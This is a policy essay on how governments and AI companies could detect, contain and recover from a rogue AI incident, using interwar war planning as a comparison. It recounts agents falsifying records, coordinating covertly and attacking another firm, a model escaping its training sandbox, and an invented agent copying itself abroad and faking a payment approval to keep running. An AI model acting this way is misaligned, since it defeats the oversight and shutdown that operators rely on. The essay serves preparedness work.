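The federal government has already taken a leading AI model out of service once, almost by accident. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's explanation, Roll Call reports, was that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

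This was a quick and effective use of a power that Congress had created for other purposes. It worked because the company obeyed and because the danger came from what customers might do with the model. It would have been little help in July, when the agents were already running inside OpenAI and were not serving customers.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

Trump's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its vice chairmen are Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an under-secretary of defence. Trump said that it would consult consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence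 director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October 2026. That gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. Its members commissioned a report from the president's scientific advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The third is the nearest to loss of control.

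The most practical part of the task force's work is a reporting system, which Michael is to build. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Their first case was smaller than the attack on Hugging Face and involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so it is not yet clear what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident.

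Companies have also made promises. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the September accord, which Trump has called "morally binding". It initially set no deadlines. In early December the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These steps may well make an incident less likely, but they don't establish what the government would do during one.

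Federal officials may have prepared more, and may know more about how they would respond to a loss of control, than they have made public. According to Hiscott and colleagues, the White House announced a framework in the summer for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to publish it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest of any bill to dealing with a rogue AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. It would require the developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the secretary of homeland security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of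 national intelligence.

The draft text of the bill, which the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu published as *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors had evidently started work before the public knew whose agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, even though the timing makes the bill look like a reaction to it. The incident then drew attention to the bill they had already drafted.

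Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if training it would cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. An operator that offers the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report a covered incident within 15 days. They could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the homeland security department, would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules.

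The bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. This is much broader than the international panel's definition because it includes cases where regaining control is easy. The bill is narrower in other respects. It counts an incident only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It also covers only systems that a company offers to others. The bill might not have applied to the July attack, the event its sponsors cite most often, because the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The exemption makes sense for tests that stay inside the laboratory, but the July attack went beyond it.

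The reporting deadline has a similar weakness. The agents set up their message board, attacked Hugging Face and mostly stopped within about five days. Under a 15-day rule, the department might have learned of the attack only when there was nothing left to shut down. An emergency order would be more useful against a slower danger, such as a model that kept misbehaving in public for weeks. The order would also work only if the company still controlled its system. A fine of $20 million a day gives a company a strong incentive to shut down its system, but the company can't do that if the system has copied itself to computers beyond the company's reach.

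The draft Kill Switch Act recognises that switching off an AI system may itself cause harm. It mentions moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version, and the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But it would leave most of the planning to the agency. War Plan Red was a very detailed plan with hardly any army to carry it out. The Act would create the opposite problem, because an official would have the power to give an order but, at first, little idea of what should follow.

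In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills lapse. Democrats then take over the House, where Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest post, so the idea is likely to return even if this version fails. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a kill-switch bill in September, while Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these proposals to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

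*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader proposals that appeared or reappeared in November and December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have the most advanced models tested, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing one of these advanced models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verifiers and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. That emergency power would take effect almost at once, but most of the draft's other measures would not do so for 18 months.

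The emergency power comes first, so in an emergency during those 18 months, the secretary would have to decide whether to halt a model before the evaluators who might advise on the decision had started work. But having no such power during that time would hardly be better.

### California's reporting law

California has gone further than Congress. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law counts a loss of control as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer to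 get around controls or monitoring.

SB 53 therefore sends reports about rogue AI to the officials who handle earthquakes and wildfires, which seems sensible, but it gives them no authority to order a shutdown. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have covered the July attack, in which nobody was hurt. Much depends on how officials interpret the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

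### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain has broad emergency powers that Parliament did not design with AI in mind. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of money, food, water and energy, so a rogue AI that disabled the power grid would surely qualify. But ministers can use these powers only if the emergency has happened or is about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law is inadequate. Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days.

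These are good safeguards against a government that invents emergencies, but they also mean that ministers cannot use the act before an emergency to make a company install a shutdown system or rehearse using it. If the company has not prepared, nobody may be able to carry out an order when it comes. In 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, drew attention to missing emergency powers for AI, and in February 2026 it examined how to govern loss of control specifically. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and advises ministers, but it has no power to order a company to stop.

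China has documents that look more like response plans. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for, but the plan covers every kind of emergency and contains very little about AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has published more specific guidance for companies that provide generative AI services. It covers four stages: preparing, monitoring and giving warning, dealing with the incident, and reviewing it.

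This procedure sets out a sequence of steps, which most of the American measures lack. Its weakness is that it seems to assume the AI system will not resist. A company can follow such a procedure when its chatbot leaks data or produces forbidden material, because the chatbot does not try to interfere. The procedure would still save time in the early hours of a worse incident, when officials may not yet know which kind they face.

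The European Union relies mainly on duties for companies. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Developers who follow the code must always assess their most capable models for four risks, including loss of control. They must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems, within five days.

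These deadlines suit an event like the one in July much better than California's 15-day deadline does, though even two days is a long time when hundreds of agents are at work. The AI Act also lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That would help against a dangerous product, but a recall does not retrieve copies already running elsewhere. Neither the act nor the code sets out how national governments should deal with those copies.

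### Military plans

The armed forces have mostly focused on controlling their own AI. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security which directs that systems in use be "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). It also directs the services to adopt AI faster and to bring in advanced models from several suppliers. A controllable system is less likely to go rogue, but the memorandum's requirement does not cover how a commander should respond to someone else's system that is already out of control.

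In the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including artificial general intelligence (systems that could match people at most intellectual work). Such a committee could write a plan for a rogue AI, or ask someone else to, but the act does not require a war plan for one.

Public documents cannot settle whether any defence ministry already has a plan for a loss of control of AI. Such a plan would probably be secret, as War Plan Red was, and a government that had called the danger a hoax would have another reason to hide it.

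## What a plan for a rogue AI would contain

Nobody knows which AI system might escape, where it would run or what it would be trying to do, so a plan for a rogue AI can't begin with an estimate of the enemy, as War Plan Red did. Researchers have started with the response instead. Gruetzemacher takes the order of steps from the standard procedure for cybersecurity incidents: detect the incident, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and recover. A government also has to decide before the emergency who will have the authority to act.

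None of the main proposals covers every step. Gruetzemacher, for example, leaves aside detection and verification, while others focus on warning signs or prevention. But together they give a fairly clear idea of what a plan would contain and where it could fail.

### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests watching AI systems the way intelligence agencies watch for a foreign attack. It distinguishes an indicator, a type of behaviour that would be a bad sign, from an indication, documented evidence that the behaviour has happened. The institute lists seven indicators. An AI system might scheme (pursue a hidden goal while appearing obedient), manipulate people, deceive them, protect itself from shutdown, or acquire computers, money or access without permission. It might also have learned the wrong goal in training, or drift away from good behaviour over time. By February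 2026 the institute had found examples of all seven.

The institute also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated cases in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern of such cases. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system.

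This scale would have been hard to apply to the attack on Hugging Face in July. The attack began in a test, like a level 1 case. But the agents falsified records, coordinated without OpenAI's knowledge and broke into another company's computers, so it showed at least three indicators as well as concealment and harm. A duty officer could have justified level 1 or a higher level. A plan would work better if it tied each action to an event that anyone can recognise, such as a model running on a computer that nobody assigned to it.

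Developers will usually see such events first. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently during a test. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other people can alter it and run it with little monitoring. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on criteria for detection, keep track of computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who report problems. Reports also have to lead to action, but they found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.

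### Verification

After a warning, someone has to find out whether an AI system is acting on its own. A thief with stolen passwords can leave much the same traces. The police can arrest a thief, and a government can retaliate against a foreign state, but neither response would stop a rogue AI.

RAND ran an exercise in which players advised the American president about a worldwide cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only after about a week of game time. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's summary of the exercise, reports that working out who was behind the attack was key to shaping an international response. The organisers chose the delay, so it is not evidence of how long this would take in practice, but it is plausible given how long OpenAI took to say publicly that the July agents were its own.

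The developer has the most detailed records, the victim has separate ones, and a technical agency such as Britain's AI Security Institute could compare them. The system may have tampered with the developer's records, as some of the July agents did, so investigators should look for records that the system could not have changed, such as a cloud provider's bills.

Officials need less certainty for small steps that are easy to undo. They can suspend one suspicious account on a hunch and restore it the next day. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before the most drastic measures, but admits that it may be hard to reach quickly. A government might then have to either risk shutting down a power grid by mistake or risk waiting until a shutdown no longer helps.

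### Authority to act

The plan has to name the person who can take each step. A night-shift engineer might stop a single job, and a company director might withdraw a product. A minister might order other companies to disconnect their data centres, if the law allowed it. Only the head of government should be able to turn off the electricity. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write rules for passing decisions upwards and practise them regularly.

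Deciding when to move up a level is harder. Gruetzemacher suggests that a government should take more drastic measures once the damage from the incident roughly matches the damage the measures would do. This is a sensible guard against panic, but it could delay action for too long. Gruetzemacher also describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet established itself elsewhere. The system would probably have done little damage by then, so officials following the rule would wait just when containment would be least disruptive. They should instead compare the damage the measures would do with the damage they expect if they do nothing, even though expected damage is harder to estimate than damage already done.

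Officials also need to distinguish between degrees of failure. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. It warns that treating all incidents alike could lead governments to overreact to minor failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

The people with authority may also be unreachable. Gruetzemacher raises the possibility that the most drastic shutdown should go ahead by default if nobody can contact those who control critical infrastructure. This seems dangerous, because an ordinary telephone failure could then help cause a national blackout. Naming several deputies would be safer.

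### Containment

Containment stops the system from spreading or acting further, though the system may survive. Gruetzemacher's method is to cut off the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that an AI system relies on. The best way to do this depends on whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

In an accident, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely, and separating them stops the problem. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which work automatically and are easy to reset. American stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading when prices fall too quickly, and nuclear reactors have systems that shut them down when conditions become unsafe.

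An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do, so Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. People would authorise each one deliberately and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. The idea comes from the escalation ladders of nuclear strategy, but here the steps are mainly meant to keep the response proportionate.

The framework sorts both kinds of response into three classes.

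| Class | What the incident justifies | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalating measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No serious limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, points at which a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, other AI systems used against it |
| 1 | Serious limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, controls on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, coordinated international action |
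| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of electricity and production |

Class 0 measures disrupt a single data centre at most. Gruetzemacher expects that a system that has spread beyond one data centre will rarely stop at two or three, so the move to Class 1 is likely to be abrupt. Class 2 measures could affect billions of people by interrupting supplies of medicine, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve them for cases where humanity was about to lose power permanently, and thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable at this level because a false alarm would be so harmful.

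All this depends on telling an accident from an adversary, and the framework includes no method for doing so. The July attack had features of both. If people mistake an adversary for an accident, they may reset the circuit breaker and release the system again. Under a cautious plan, responders would use the circuit breaker first, because little is lost by using it, and leave the system disconnected until investigators understood what had happened.

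Circuit breakers would do little about what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", in which people come to depend on AI systems over several years and lose the skill to manage without them. A change this gradual may have no point at which a circuit breaker should trip.

A company can contain an AI system most easily by limiting what it can do before anything goes wrong. Apollo Research advises asking where a system will work, what tools it will have and what it may do with them. Renting extra computers is much harder for a scheduling assistant that can't spend money. But Apollo expects commercial and strategic pressure to weaken such limits as AI systems take on more important work.

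### What a company can already do

In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models found a gap in the filters on a restricted training environment and reached the internet. The company's circuit breaker, a kill switch, failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The agent ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

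In November OpenAI described a better one. *Control Room* explains that a central system now tracks the models working across the company's research computers and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives more detail in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training, and raise an alarm or pause the job depending on how serious a problem they find. A job needs permission each time it has a model produce more output, and it can't get permission once Control Room has marked it as stopped. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the system briefly stores earlier permissions, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate.

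If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all requests fail until it works again. Gruetzemacher recommends the same principle for circuit breakers in general. But it means any fault in Control Room can interrupt all of the company's most advanced research, which may tempt staff to look for ways to bypass the system. OpenAI has also moved training offline. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

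This is a large improvement, though the 35 seconds can't be compared directly with the two and a half hours in September. The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job, which excludes the time it takes to notice a problem. Control Room also works only on computers that OpenAI controls.

### Three last resorts

If a dangerous system had already spread around the world, a government might consider much more drastic measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

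One option is to release other AI systems against the rogue AI. Some could multiply and use up the computing power it needed. Others, which Vermeer calls "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete its copies. A government could give the hunters whole data centres, a big advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal its computing power. But Vermeer doubts that a hunter kept under human control could beat an opponent without such restraints. If a hunter escaped control, people would have two rogue AIs to deal with. An off switch built into the multiplying systems might also be a weakness that the rogue AI could exploit.

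Another option is to shut down much of the internet, so that copies of the rogue AI could not spread or coordinate. A government could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or disconnect cables and the exchanges where networks meet. But the internet has few central points of failure, and many of the companies that run its main networks are outside the United States. The address system is more centralised, but copies of its records would keep most of it working for about a day, and a capable AI might manage without it. Disconnecting the exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could probably still take other routes.

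Shutting down the internet would have severe side effects, because banks, emergency services and the control systems of power stations all use it. It would also leave existing copies of the rogue AI intact, and people would have to organise the search for them without the internet.

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer calculates that it might take about 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. The walls of large data centres might protect the computers inside, and nobody could be sure without trying it. The pulse could also wreck electricity grids, which might hurt the people fighting the rogue AI more than the AI itself. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate.

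Vermeer considers none of these options reliable. He thinks the countering AI is the most likely of the three to work, but also highly speculative. But he deliberately considered only measures with worldwide reach that one country could take on its own. A government that knew where the rogue AI was running could cut the power to those data centres, with far less damage. If it had already made arrangements with other governments, it could ask them to do the same. Vermeer says that coordination before a crisis could make other options available, which is a better argument for having a plan than any of the three last resorts.

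### Removing the threat

Gruetzemacher warns that if people lift the containment measures while a copy of the system survives, they will be roughly back where they started. After an accident, it may be enough to disable whatever allowed the AI systems to coordinate, then restart them in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. But an adversarial system may have left dormant copies on ordinary devices, and if it is still running, it may also try to deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it.

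The developer would have to tell cloud providers, device makers and security companies how to recognise the system's files so that they could look for them. Gruetzemacher would also use Vermeer's hunters, but only at this stage, because they would work too slowly to contain an incident.

The surest method is to replace the affected equipment, or to leave the networks disconnected indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept this unless the incident had already come close to destroying civilisation. Without such measures, no search can prove that every copy is gone. The plan therefore has to specify how long to search and who may declare the search over. Political pressure to reconnect everything would be intense, so it would be best to choose that person in advance.

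### Recovery and preparation

Recovery has to repair the damage from both the incident and the response, and after a serious incident the response may well have done more. Losing digital networks for only a few days could badly disrupt supply chains, and a power cut could stop life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher would judge a recovery partly by its speed, but also by whether it left people free to change course later, so a government that restored the electricity but kept its emergency powers would have recovered badly.

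Much of this work has to be done before an incident. Stockpiles of food and medicine would make a shutdown less harmful, and leaders who expected the harm to be manageable would be more willing to order one when it was necessary.

Gruetzemacher also wants people to be able to recover from some incidents that would otherwise be beyond anyone's control. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from equipment that people controlled. Power stations could have shutdown controls that nobody could override through a computer network. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not get around, so people would not have to outwit it.

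Gruetzemacher calls these measures "politically tractable", at least compared with slowing AI development. This seems optimistic, because many of them would have limited effect unless countries around the world adopted them, and Gruetzemacher admits that it is unclear which organisation could manage the work.

### A moderate incident, hour by hour

An invented example shows how the steps might fit together. A software company runs AI agents that book lorries for supermarkets and hospitals. One Friday evening, a manager tells the agents to keep deliveries moving no matter what during overnight maintenance, which will involve switching the agents off.

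At 2 a.m., the company's bank queries a payment for rented computers abroad. The night engineer finds copies of an agent running on them and still booking lorries. She halts the agents on the company's own machines within a minute, but the copies abroad keep running.

At 3 a.m., the engineer calls her director, who calls the government's duty officer. Under the company's rules, any model on an unassigned computer is an emergency, so she doesn't have to decide whether this one is serious enough to report.

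**5 a.m.** Government specialists join the call. A thief could have rented the computers. According to the agents' log, a maintenance worker approved the payment, but the worker denies it and the bank has no record of any approval. The specialists think the agent probably made up the entry.

**6 a.m.** The cloud provider suspends the accounts. It can do this before anyone has established who is to blame, because the payment was unauthorised either way.

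**8 a.m.** The bank finds payments to a second provider, in another country. Its night desk asks for a court order.

**10 a.m.** Hospitals begin to complain because, with the agents off, nobody has booked the morning's medicine deliveries. The company brings back its old booking software and puts staff on the phones, so recovery begins before containment is complete.

**2 p.m.** A minister considers ordering network operators to block the second provider entirely, a Class 1 measure that would also cut off several clinics that use it. The copies are wasting money and booking too many lorries, but they don't seem to be spreading. She decides against the block and calls her foreign counterpart.

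**8 p.m.** The second provider suspends the accounts.

By Sunday afternoon, searchers have found one more copy, idle on a customer's server. They can't tell whether the agent hid it there or left it behind. On Wednesday the company restarts its agents without the ability to spend money and watches them for a month.

This incident falls well short of loss of control in the strict sense, but the second provider's copies ran for twelve hours after the bank discovered them because nobody had arranged in advance how to ask for their suspension. The minister's decision would also have been harder if the copies had reacted to the first suspension by moving to new computers. The specialists would then have had good reason to think they were facing an adversary, and a block that cut off clinics might have seemed less harmful than leaving the copies running.

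### Where the military model fits badly

War planners could give orders to the forces they counted on, but the systems in a plan for a rogue AI mostly belong to private companies, which also hold the records and employ the people who know how to stop those systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI chose to pause its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August. OpenAI has promised in its published policy to halt development if a model becomes too dangerous for its safeguards, but Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) says this commitment is voluntary. A government can pass laws to compel companies to act, but it would still depend on their engineers to carry out its orders, and some of those engineers would work in other countries.

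War Plan Red assumed Britain would need forty days to gather its fleet at Halifax, but the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two days. A committee that has to meet before anyone can act would be too slow for such an incident, so the plan has to let junior people and some machines act first. This increases the risk of a mistaken shutdown, which is another reason to make the early steps easy to reverse.

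A rogue AI would have no territory to invade. It might run on computers in a dozen countries, and Gruetzemacher concedes that containing it could require those countries' cooperation or a violation of their sovereignty. It would also use the same infrastructure as everyone else. The American planners could hope to cut off Canada's electricity and keep their own, but a government that cut power to a rogue AI might also cut it to its own hospitals.

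Finally, wars usually end when one side can no longer fight, or when its government surrenders and orders its remaining troops to lay down their arms. Nobody could surrender on behalf of every copy of an AI system, or be certain that the last copy was gone. Officials would have to decide when to stop searching, at the risk of having missed one.

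## What planning and gaming teach the people who do it

A plan for a rogue AI would depend on people who had practised it, and its defenders can argue that the practice would be worthwhile even if no AI system ever escaped. Defenders of the colour plans make the same argument. Several classes of officers worked on War Plan Red before the Army dropped it, and some of them later held high command in the Second World War, though it is harder to show that the work made them better commanders.

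### A year at the Army War College

Bruscino's *Developing Strategists* follows one student, Major Dwight Eisenhower, through the Army War College's course of 1927–28. The class had about ninety full-time students, mostly majors and lieutenant colonels, with a few from the Navy and the Marines. Until early April they worked in committees on subjects such as recruitment, supply and the strength of the British Empire. Each committee presented its findings to the whole class, which then debated them. The faculty gave no grades. Colonel Lytle Brown, the assistant commandant, told the students that their reward or punishment would be their classmates' opinion of them.

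The students then spent nearly eight weeks writing a complete plan for a war with Britain, code-named Red. Some had already studied the Red plans of two earlier classes. The faculty issued a directive as if from the president and appointed students to act as the Army's chief of staff, the chief of naval operations and the assistant secretary of war, with the other students on their staffs. The plan had to cover everything from raising the army to feeding it, and the faculty wanted "a war plan which can be signed on the dotted line".

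In June the students tested their plan in a war game. They also solved map problems, in which an officer studies a situation on a map, decides what to do and writes the orders. Then they drove out to look at the ground, half of each party as defenders and half as invaders. Eisenhower's group inspected the coast of New Jersey. The Army decided against a correspondence version of the course, largely because students could not play the games by post.

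Brown said in 1927 that the college's work was never wasted, but that "its results lie mainly in the minds of those who study there". So the claim that planning trains people was made before the victory that later seemed to confirm it. By the spring, though, the main purpose was to work out what forces the country would need, and the faculty told Eisenhower's class that any instruction they now received was a "by-product of practice".

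Eisenhower remembered one planning problem for fifteen years. In the problem, an enemy had landed in Connecticut, and the students carefully calculated the most advanced line they could supply and defend. Major General William Connor, the commandant, told them they should have attacked at once with whatever they had, and kept attacking until the invader had to stop and reorganise. In March 1943 Eisenhower, by then the Allied commander in North Africa, wrote to Connor that he had described this solution to his staff the previous November, when some advisers wanted to build up their bases before advancing on Tunis.

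This is unusually good evidence because it connects one lesson to one decision. Bruscino takes it as a sign that the exercises on Red had a lasting effect. But Connor had written in February that he hoped he was fighting the war through his former students, so Eisenhower may have agreed partly out of kindness. The rush to Tunis had also not succeeded quickly, and Eisenhower's army was still fighting for Tunisia when he wrote. And the lesson came from Connor's criticism of the students' answer, so they could have learned it from an exercise about any invader.

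### The class of 1934

By the early 1930s Douglas MacArthur, the Army's chief of staff, thought the old colour plans "wooden and unimaginative". Abrahamson (2005) writes in *Rainbow*, a review of Henry Gole's book *The Road to Rainbow*, that MacArthur sent his chief war planner, George Simonds, to run the Army War College in 1932. Gole, who worked from 25 footlockers of course papers, found that from 1934 the students studied wars in which the United States fought as part of one alliance against another.

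Many of their questions closely matched those of the real war. Should the allies defeat Germany before Japan? Should they start with North Africa or Italy? What should Washington do if France fell quickly and Germany began bombing Britain? Other assignments were further from what happened, such as one in which Germany tried to seize Brazil as a base for operations against Mexico and the United States.

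Gole's findings correct the Army's official historians, who had criticised pre-war planners for thinking mostly about wars against a single enemy until 1939. The findings also explain how the small War Plans Division could write the later Rainbow plans so fast. But they weaken the case for planning for implausible wars, because the work that looks most useful began after the college had moved to more realistic scenarios. The best reply is that in 1934 it was hard to tell which scenarios were realistic. A year later Congress passed the first of several laws meant to keep the country out of foreign wars, so an American alliance against Germany was almost politically unthinkable.

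Opinions differed even within the class of 1934. William Halsey, later a famous admiral, had just come from the Naval War College and recalled that the Army's course dealt with "wars, not campaigns". Omar Bradley, later one of Eisenhower's chief commanders, complained that the planning was not realistic enough and wrote, "I often thought I was wasting my time." Bruscino treats Bradley as an exception among the graduates, most of whom praised the course, but Bradley attended in the year that Gole's realistic scenarios began. A review of *The Road to Rainbow* quotes the commandant telling the same class that a planner "has no real work to keep him from going mad, except housemaid's work", and that the rest was "endless rehearsals".

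### How a naval game worked

Students at the Naval War College in Newport learned mainly by playing war games. The naval historian Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that the games helped enormously, and perhaps decisively, to turn the US Navy into the fleet that won the Pacific war. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he explains that each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", which usually followed all or part of the plan for war with Japan.

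Students played a campaign on charts and a battle on a large board with model ships. Each side began by writing an estimate of the situation. Officers had to consider what the enemy might do before choosing their own course, then write orders their subordinates could follow. Umpires applied the rules. The 1923 rulebook was 110 pages long, according to *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), an online discussion the Hoover Institution held when it put the college's game papers on the internet. It covered gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines, aircraft and communications, and included tables for calculating damage. Afterwards the staff wrote up the results and criticised the players' decisions.

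Newport always put students on both sides of its war games, so each student faced a classmate who was trying to make the plan fail. Friedman contrasts this with British and, he suspects, Japanese practice, in which officers rehearsed what they intended to do and then asked whether anything could go wrong.

Student officers played more than 300 games between the wars. The historian Vlahos (1980) lists them in *The Blue Sword*, though Friedman found that the records of some games have since disappeared. Just after the First World War, the students mostly replayed old battles or simulated fighting the Royal Navy, which was then the fleet to match. Later they concentrated on Japan, as the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider explains in another Hoover Institution essay.

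### The game that changed the plan

Until 1933 the U.S. fleet planned to steam directly to the Philippines in a war with Japan, a plan Friedman calls "the through ticket to Manila". In that year's Big Game the Americans won the sea battle, as they usually did, because they had more ships. But most of their battleships had holes below the waterline and would stay afloat only while their pumps kept running, and the southern Philippines had no floating docks to repair them. The Japanese could use their dockyards at home. Manila had also fallen before the American fleet could arrive.

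Captain Wilbur Van Auken, the college's evaluator, pointed out that the winning fleet would sink at its anchorages. His report went to the chief of naval operations, who replaced the direct voyage with a "step by step" advance across the Pacific. The Navy fought in much this way from 1943 to 1945.

If Friedman is right about this sequence, few games can have had such a large effect. The 1933 game seems to have made the Navy's leaders act on a weakness that other people already knew about. An army officer commented afterwards that the Army had known Manila would fall first, and that the Navy had been fooling itself for years. Earlier games had also raised doubts. According to *Being “Red”*, from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), it was apparent by the early 1930s that the US Navy might well lose.

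The college gained little from its success. The Navy soon moved it from the office of the chief of naval operations to the educational system and stopped asking for its views on new warships. Friedman could not find out why. But the Navy's war plans division still received reports of the games and accepted only officers who had played them.

The games also taught individual officers about weapons they had never used. Raymond Spruance was a cruiser specialist, but he had seen at Newport what aircraft could do and commanded carriers successfully at the Battle of Midway in 1942. Halsey arrived as a destroyer officer and left wanting to train in aviation. Ernest King, who later led the Navy, played in the 1933 game. Jon Scott Logel, a historian who teaches war gaming at Newport, thinks that game influenced King's advice to keep carriers apart from the main fleet.

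### What the games missed

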